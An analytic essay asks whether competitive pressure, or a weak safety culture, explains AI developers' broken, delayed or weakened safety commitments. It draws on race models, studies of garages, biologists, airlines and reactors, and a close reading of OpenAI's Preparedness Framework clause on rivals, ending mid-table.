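# Competitive Pressure as an Explanation for AI Developers' Broken or Weakened Safety Commitments

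## What counts as a lapse, and the two explanations for it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They publicly promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to publish what they find, and in some cases to stop work on a model they cannot make safe enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all made such promises, and critics have accused all five of missing, delaying or rewriting some of them. When a developer fails to keep a safety promise, many observers conclude that it cares too little about safety. Another possible explanation is competitive pressure. A developer that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs may lose customers, investors and staff, and perhaps nearly any company in that position would have failed to keep the promise.

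### Where developers make their promises

Most of a developer's own promises are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, describes conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short and provisions for revising the policy as developers learn more. Developers usually publish a system card (or model card) with each major model, reporting how they tested it and what they found.

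Outsiders who score developers' records rely heavily on two pledges that many companies made together. In one, from July 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments, which included attacking their own models to find faults, guarding unreleased models against theft, and publishing a report on every significant new release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that report should cover safety evaluations, limitations and effects on society. The duty applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and that the White House changed the scope in September 2023 to models stronger than the signing company's own best.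 Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

The other pledge came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, records that signatories also promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But their approaches "may evolve" provided that they publish their reasons, and they may withhold information whose release would increase risk or do disproportionate commercial harm.

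### Breach, delay and dilution

A commitment lapse is a public safety commitment that a developer breaks, fulfils late, or weakens before it falls due.

A breach occurs when a developer fails to keep a commitment that is still in force. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul pledge, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices. Even for a breach this simple, counts differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories as in default. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had six companies with no framework. It listed two others separately: IBM, which had summarized its existing governance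 practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI on its own devices. Reaching eight seems to require counting both of these companies as in default.

Other breaches are in dispute because the parties disagree about what the promise required. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework that promised to place each new model in a risk tier, from one to three, for each of four dangers. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to an analysis by the Midas Project, a watchdog group (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that it was confident it was complying, and that its older framework, under which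 it did publish evaluations, remained the foundation of its approach. Whether the missing tiers amount to a breach depends on how one reads the newer framework. Such disputes are hard to settle when the wording is loose, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether developers have kept them.

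A delay occurs when a developer fulfils a commitment late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that sixty British lawmakers called this a breach of trust, while Google DeepMind maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Part of the dispute is over which version of the model counted as the release. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the lawmakers' letter, dates the card to 16 April in its chronology, *Open Letter Background Information*. Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" that day, and PauseAI treats the two versions as essentially the same. On that view the card was due in March, but if only the preview counted as a release, the card came out on time.

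A late commitment can't be distinguished from a broken one until the developer fulfills it. When the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft made up largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller framework in August. An observer would therefore have recorded a breach in May but a delay in September. For this reason, comparisons between lapses and market events need to date each lapse from the day the promise was due.

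Dilution is a lapse in which a developer rewrites a commitment so that it requires less. In the best-known case, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this finding and noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns.

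A developer can revise its safety framework without diluting it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. Some changes clarify a test or add a duty. A single revision can also tighten one promise and loosen another, so lapses are better counted by promise than by document. The Seoul text allows approaches to evolve, so a developer that weakens its framework and publishes its reasons may have diluted its own commitment without breaching the Seoul one.

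A developer that uses an exception written into its promise has not breached it either, because it has done what it told the public it would do. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. The White House pledge covers only models beyond the frontier, so if OpenAI was right about the comparison, it owed no report under that pledge. Counting such a case as a breach would confuse a weak promise with a broken one and penalize developers who state their conditions openly. Nor is it a breach to act within the terms of a competitor-contingent commitment, one whose strength depends on what other developers do, such as OpenAI's clause on rivals who release risky models without comparable safeguards.

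The exception must be in the text before the developer needs it. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking, classifies this as ignoring the rules. That is correct unless the framework already exempted coding models. A developer that adds a new exception to an existing commitment has diluted it.

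### The dispositional explanation

Safety culture means the shared, lasting habits, priorities and beliefs that shape how an organization handles risk. The idea comes from industries where accidents kill people. Safety engineers rank cultures on a five-level scale, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends to auditors of AI companies. The lowest level is "pathological", where people respond to bad news with blame and denial. The next three are reactive, bureaucratic and proactive. The highest is "generative", where people look for hidden faults before anything goes wrong.

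*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats culture as something that makes certain actions legitimate. In a good safety culture, a junior pilot can overrule a senior one when safety demands it. The paper also warns against seeing culture as a component that a company can install. A company can publish a framework without anyone on its staff feeling entitled to stop a launch. The company could even keep every promise in the framework by rote and still rate no higher than "bureaucratic" on the engineers' scale.

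The dispositional explanation holds that a lapse comes from something stable in the organization, such as its safety culture. So if a careless culture caused a late system card, the same developer should also be careless about other promises, in quiet months as well as busy ones. Outsiders can rarely observe safety culture directly, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that its reliance on documented practices may undervalue culture. Kept and broken promises are public, so observers tend to use them as a proxy for it.

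### The situational explanation, and how to measure pressure

The situational explanation holds that most organizations in the same circumstances would have lapsed. Those circumstances could include a shortage of testers or a sudden change in the law, but people most often name competitive pressure, meaning the expected loss of market position, money or staff from being slower or more careful than rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the danger as a race to the bottom and draws on earlier work that treats it as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to lose by taking care alone. One lapse may also lead to others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that a developer that weakens its standards gives the others a market incentive to follow. Gallagher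 attributes weakened commitments to companies writing and judging their own rules in a competitive market, and attributes little to negligence.

Commentators often cite competitive pressure after a lapse has happened. When Google's model card failed to appear in 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted two experts who blamed the rush to be first. They may well have been right, but if the lapse is itself the evidence of pressure, no case could ever count against the explanation. Pressure therefore has to be measured independently of whether anyone lapsed. It takes at least four forms, and each needs its own measure.

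One measure of competitive pressure is the number of days between a developer's release and the nearest release by a competitor, which is easy to compile. Another is the developer's place on a public leaderboard such as Arena, which the Future of Life Institute used in choosing which companies to grade. This is a rough guide to how far the developer has fallen behind. Neither measure captures what a company expects its rivals to do. A company may hurry because it believes a rival will launch next week, and if the rival then postpones, outsiders will see no sign of that pressure. Companies in the lead can feel pressure too. Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks by "meaningful margins" in the same weeks that it had no model card to show.

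The natural measure of a developer's **funding needs** is how many months it can run on its cash, or how soon it must raise more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups face pressure to survive as well as to win the race for market dominance, and that the two pressures together push care further below the efficient level. But private companies seldom disclose how much cash they have, and almost never disclose what investors told them in the last funding round. The measure also fits Google and Meta badly, because both can fund AI from their other businesses, and any financial pressure on their AI teams comes from internal budget fights.

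Competition for staff is visible in pay offers and departures. Felstead cites a package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one engineer away from Apple. Departures are harder to interpret, because people leave for more than one reason. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 and warned publicly of risks. A raw count of resignations would record those exits as competitive pressure, but they may be symptoms of the culture, which the measure is supposed to exclude.

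**Rivalry between states** can be tracked by the gap in capability or price between the best American and Chinese models. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download were eroding the commercial edge of the large American developers by November 2026. A price gap doesn't capture political pressure, such as officials telling companies that growth comes before safety, as the American vice president did at the Paris summit in 2025. All American developers also face Chinese competition at once, so that competition cannot by itself explain why one of them lapsed in a given month and another did not.

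### The argument from pressure

Put together, the case for reading lapses as products of circumstance runs as follows.

1. Rivalry can lower the care that developers take.
2. Developers lapse when competitive pressure on them is high.
3. Developers under equal pressure lapse about equally.
4. Therefore a lapse says little about the safety culture of the developer that committed it.

Premise 1 claims only that competition can reduce safety through a particular mechanism. It doesn't require that competition always does so, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Premise 2 is about timing, and it could be false even if premise 1 is true, for instance if developers miss as many deadlines in slack periods as in frantic ones. The argument depends most on premise 3. If two developers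 face the same pressure and only one gives way, something about the developers must explain the difference, and culture is an obvious candidate.

An example with invented figures shows why the conclusion would follow. Suppose that under heavy pressure 80% of careless developers and 70% of careful ones would lapse. A lapse then multiplies the odds that a developer is careless by 80/70, or about 1.14, which makes it very weak evidence of carelessness. If the figures under light pressure are 40% and 5%, a lapse multiplies the odds by eight. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two kinds of developer behave in the same situation, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that they behave much the same. The two explanations can also both be partly true, because pressure raises the lapse rate for both groups in this example, and culture may affect how much it rises.

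The argument has a gap even if all three premises hold. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of people and copy one another's practices, so they could all share a poor safety culture. They would then lapse about equally under equal pressure, and the culture would still be to blame. Showing that *most organizations* would have lapsed requires evidence from firms outside the AI industry that have different habits and face comparable pressure.

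The answer matters to anyone who treats adherence as a sign of culture, such as a regulator deciding whom to inspect, an engineer choosing an employer, or a journalist citing adherence scores from Wang and colleagues or others. If circumstances drive most lapses, a high score may reflect little more than ample cash and a lull in competition, and will fall when either ends. Replacing the worst offender's executives would then change little, while a rule binding every developer at once might change a good deal. Wrongly blaming circumstances is just as harmful as wrongly blaming culture, because a developer whose own habits are at fault could blame its competitors for every broken promise, and regulators would have no reason to examine those habits.

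## Whether rivalry and money trouble lower safety, in theory and in other industries

Premise 1 of the argument from pressure is that rivalry can lower the care developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put this idea into a small mathematical model ten years before companies made their commitments at the White House. The model's result is more specific than the general claim that competition is bad for safety. Economists have also measured how rivalry and shortage of money affect the care taken in garages, laboratories, airlines and power stations, with mixed results.

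### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity could represent the business it would lose to the winner, without any dislike.

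Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a lead of d. How much safety it can afford depends on whether the follower would gain by overtaking. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the follower an expected payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the lead by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d. Its payoff is then about s − d, the chance that its own AI works. So the follower is content to stay behind as long as

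s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore sets its safety level at d/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, it would lose, because the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

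In this model, safety falls when the leader has only a narrow lead. If the nearest rival is far enough behind, the leader is as careful as it would be alone. An explanation of lapses based on the model should therefore consider the gap between a developer and its nearest competitor before the number of competitors. The number matters indirectly, because with more teams the second-placed one is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are drawn at random from a range as wide as the enmity, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five.

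The enmity in this calculation is the follower's. The leader gives up precautions because of what the follower would otherwise do, so the leader's good intentions don't help much. This explanation is purely situational, but Armstrong and colleagues partly assumed it by giving every team the same values, which leaves no room for a developer with an unusually careless culture. The model can therefore illustrate premise 3, that developers under equal pressure lapse about equally, but it can't be evidence for it.

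Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this general kind with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The maximum chance of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

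The data supported neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not measurably change how people played, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices. In an analysis the researchers devised afterwards, the state of the race did predict them. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of an unsafe move by roughly a quarter, although that result was statistically fragile. These findings fit the model's emphasis on relative position, but they don't show what competition adds, because every participant had a rival and the rules never changed.

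### When rivals can watch, promise and punish

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances steadily on its own. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

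The effect of rivalry then depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose, for illustration, that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept to the pace of safety research. Racing would then leave both worse off once the effective risk of disaster passed 5% a year, though each might still race for fear that the other would.

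The two models also differ on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases when teams learn about each other's capabilities. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is one in two if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and two in three if everyone knows every team's. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the second model, the contest is long enough for firms to respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival holding back has a reason to keep doing the same.

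This kind of restraint is unlikely to prevent most of the lapses on record. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would ruin them too, but a developer runs no such risk by publishing a system card late.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put less of it into safety and more into speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market. So even if money trouble makes firms careless, having more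 money would not necessarily make them safer.

None of these models covers every way the industry could develop. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, objects that modellers have concentrated on arms races and winner-takes-all contests, and points out that laboratories could also share safety benchmarks or jointly attack one another's models to find faults. Several developers have sold competing models for years. If second place is still very profitable, the equivalent of enmity is low, and under Armstrong's formula the leader can then take more safety precautions.

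*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) added safety promises, the subject of this debate, to a model of a development race. Working safely lowers a team's payoff in every round. Working unsafely avoids that loss and is faster, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the team's winnings. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on how likely that disaster is.

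- Above about 78%, teams choose safety without any outside push.
- Below about 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to both teams.
- Between the two, both would do better if both were safe, yet each tends to drift into unsafe work.

These calculations count only the developers' own gains and losses. Including the harm that a disaster does to everyone else widens the range in which society would want safe work but not get it.

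Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it. If a team breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution slows that team down as a penalty. A team that never promised is not punished. When partners can punish with little loss of their own speed, the strategy of promising, keeping the promise and punishing cheats does best in the lower part of the middle range, and teams work safely in the upper part as well. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams start to make the promise and then ignore it.

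On this account, a voluntary promise can change the effect of rivalry only if breaking it has consequences for the developer. AI developers' promises, such as the unchecked White House commitments, have mostly carried no such consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the laboratories themselves define the risks their commitments address and choose the criteria for evaluating them. Han's model would predict that some developers sign and do not comply, and it needs no assumption about their cultures to do so.

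*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A low legal minimum on the second company's safety can lead the first to cut its own spending on safety, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. In other cases, a minimum makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, because each can spend on safety without worrying that the other won't.

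### Garages and laboratories

Theory can show that rivalry might lower care, but finding out whether it does in practice, and by how much, takes data from firms that face different amounts of rivalry. The largest study of this kind covers vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price. Garages therefore can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests that 11,423 garages carried out from 2007 to 2010, and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each.

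Each additional nearby competitor raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on which features of the car and the area the researchers controlled for. 93% of cars pass anyway, so even at the low end of the range, one more competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

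Bennett and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for the higher pass rates in areas with many garages. Some garages test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect of competition was also strong for cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer cars. These results make cheating a much better explanation than cars in better condition or quicker service.

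With each additional competitor, pass rates rose about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. New garages had good reason to worry, since 40% of them closed within a year. But with no competitor nearby, they were stricter than established garages. Competitive pressure can explain that reversal, while a fixed habit of leniency among new garages can't.

The study compares garages in the same area with one another and doesn't follow a given garage as competitors arrive, which limits how far it supports premise 1. Strict garages in crowded places may have gone out of business, leaving the lenient ones behind. Competition would still have produced the leniency in that case, but by selecting firms with lax habits rather than by changing any firm's behaviour. That would make it harder to treat pressure and culture as rival explanations.

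The effect is also modest compared with the scale of the fraud, at one extra car in a hundred per competitor. Earlier studies, mostly of an older and more easily manipulated test, estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Rivalry can therefore lower care and still account for only a small share of the carelessness.

Research on carmakers found a similar pattern. After Volkswagen admitted fitting devices that recognized a laboratory test, researchers used on-road emissions data to identify manufacturers whose cars polluted more than they should. They measured competition by a company's market share and by the number of close substitutes for each model. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

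Scientists racing to publish resemble AI developers more closely than garages do, because the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public databank. The databank scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so its quality can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. They estimated how desirable each project was by predicting, from the protein's known features, how many citations its structure would attract. Their main sample had about 16,000 structures.

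Teams were 60% more likely to race each other for structures near the top of that ranking than for those near the bottom. Scientists finished the top structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. That is a large drop, enough to take a structure of average quality down to about the 24th percentile.

Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the gap in quality by only a tenth, so the difficulty of solving important proteins probably explains little of it. Hill and Stein also looked at about 4,200 structures from publicly funded consortia, which aim to map as many proteins as possible and seldom publish papers about them. For these groups, the link between a protein's importance and poor quality was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, scientists led to expect strong competition worked faster and made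 fewer quality checks.

The most useful comparison for this question is between projects by the same senior scientist. Hill and Stein found that the more desirable projects were still of lower quality, by a similar amount. A scientist's habits and standards presumably don't change from one protein to the next, so the difference must come from the projects. No study of garages or carmakers described here separates the effects of circumstances from those of character as clearly. The same method can be used to compare models released by a single AI developer.

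### Airlines and employers short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 to test whether airlines have more accidents when they earn less. The study compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, because an accident can itself reduce profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical carrier in the 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise because accidents are so rare, and it falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

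When Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the estimated link between low profits and later accidents became larger and more precise. This addresses the objection that some managers are good at both making money and keeping aircraft safe while others are bad at both. Stable differences in management could explain why some airlines have more accidents than others, but not why the same airline had more accidents after lean years than after good ones.

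The effect was concentrated in small carriers, where the same rise in margin was associated with about a fifth fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest carriers. Small and medium-sized airlines also reported fewer lesser incidents when they were more profitable, while large airlines reported more. The incident figures are less reliable, however, because airlines decide to some extent what to report. Rose suggested that large carriers may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American safety regulator, may monitor them more closely. If easier finance is the reason, a shortage of cash should matter less for an AI team inside a company as rich as Google.

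Workplace injuries follow a similar pattern across many industries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and after its cash flow falls, and that they decline after a windfall. They also found that injuries substantially reduce a company's value. Companies short of cash were therefore cutting back on safety even though it was worth money to them, which means that a firm that cares about safety may still cut it in a bad year.

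Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, studied the pressure on managers to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher in companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than in companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The higher injury rates came with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. Managers seem to have met the forecasts partly by cutting back on safety.

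Airlines may behave in the same way. According to Brigham Young University, a study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% departure from an airline's performance target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding, which implies that the airlines in the worst financial shape should be the most dangerous. The studies cover different periods and samples, so they may both be right about different firms. For AI developers, Rose's finding suggests tracking how much money a developer has left, while the studies of targets suggest looking for a goal just within reach, such as a promised launch date or a revenue figure that a funding round depends on. A developer that has already missed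 its launch date, or has no hope of meeting it, may feel less pressure to skip a test than one that could still meet the date by doing so.

### When competition makes firms more careful

Two well-known studies found that competition either did not reduce safety or improved it. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined security flaws shared by software from different companies. Companies released a fix sooner when direct competitors shared the flaw. They also released it sooner when the flaw affected companies in other markets, perhaps because one company's fix reveals the flaw to attackers. In this case, moving faster improves safety, because an earlier fix protects customers sooner.

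When several American states opened their electricity markets, around half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that had to sell power in the market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that were not sold. Safety did not deteriorate at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect it. An owner selling at market prices loses revenue whenever a fault shuts the reactor down, so it has a strong interest in preventing faults, and the same federal inspectors visit the plant whoever owns it.

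In aviation, a third case, competition grew much fiercer after the American government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Rose's data show no increase in accident risk afterwards, though they could have revealed one, so more competition need not mean more accidents. This is compatible with the finding on profits, since an industry can become safer overall while its poorest firms lag behind.

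For competition to raise quality, customers have to reward care as well as notice it. A common explanation for why these cases differ from the garages is that customers could see the quality, but that is incomplete. Drivers in New York could see whether their cars had passed, and a pass was what they wanted. Structural biologists could look up the quality score of every protein in the databank, yet the credit still went to whoever published first.

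The other condition is that a failure quickly costs the firm itself a lot. A reactor that shuts down costs its owner money the same day. When a garage passes a car that should have failed its emissions test, the pollution spreads across the whole city, and the garage loses nothing unless an inspector catches it.

Thanassoulis (2022) shows that, in theory, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing, or if the ethical choice stirs people's emotions. An AI developer could try to specialize by marketing itself as the careful one, but this works only if buyers will pay for care and can tell whether they are getting it.

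By these standards, AI developers look more like the garages than the reactors, at least for the promises that critics write about most. Customers can judge a model's usefulness, speed and price, but they have to rely on the developer's own system card to learn whether it properly tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. Some customers will prefer a laxer product, because a model that refuses fewer requests is more convenient.

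The harm from failure also falls largely on others. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks and put much of the responsibility for addressing those risks on developers. They also ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. The ranking is evidence of how widely specialists believe premise 1, but it doesn't measure what competition has done. Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines. A company that wins a race to develop a vaccine earns nothing until it convinces a regulator that the product is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product and profit.

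But the conditions differ from one promise to another, even within the same company. A developer that lets someone steal an unreleased model loses a valuable asset, possibly to a rival. Business customers notice when a model makes things up or deletes their files, and they can switch to another developer. Competition should therefore push developers to take more care over security and reliability. It should do the most damage to safety reports, tests for rare catastrophic misuse and promises to pause, where care is expensive, hard to see and mainly of benefit to outsiders. If competitive pressure explains most lapses, they should be concentrated in those areas. If a developer is equally careless about guarding its own models, competition would be a weaker excuse.

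## Safety promises that change if a rival cuts corners

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) includes a rule on what the company may do if another developer neglects precautions against catastrophic misuse. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

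The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model has High capability if it makes severe harm significantly easier to cause by existing means, for example by giving meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It has Critical capability if it creates a new means of causing severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

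The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's board can reverse leadership's decision, but no one outside the company has a vote.

### What section 4.3 allows

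Section 4.3 of the framework, headed "Marginal risk", applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI doesn't mention lost customers or revenue in the section.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", so a rumour or a rival's launch plan would not be enough. It is unclear whether the company must confirm only that the rival's system exists and lacks comparable safeguards, or also that the system has raised the risk of severe harm, which is much harder to show.

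OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same capability area and on three conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

The first condition is the most important. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because OpenAI makes the assessment itself and does not define "meaningfully". The second requires the company to admit a change but not to say how large it is. OpenAI says the third is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but the minimum standard it sets could be very low, since the least careful developer determines it.

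OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the policy, has a shorter version that leaves out the promise to share information and commits to safeguards "at a level more protective" without specifying more protective than what. The announcement is stricter in other respects. It mentions only rivals that release a system, not those that just develop one, and OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape "has actually changed", which favours the harder of the two tests.

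Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet the three conditions. Fortune added that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The framework's change log describes section 4.3 as a clarification, but for anyone who had relied on the old rule, a new exception that depends on what rivals do weakens the commitment.

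### A second way for rivals to affect decisions

Section 4.2 of the framework sets out how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers what OpenAI's own model can do, what harm could follow and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, taking into account any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The group considers this last factor in every such decision, and none of the conditions in section 4.3 apply to it.

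| | Section 4.2 | Section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Every decision on whether safeguards are sufficient | After a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence about the rival | A review of deployed models and public evidence of their safeguards | Rigorous confirmation |
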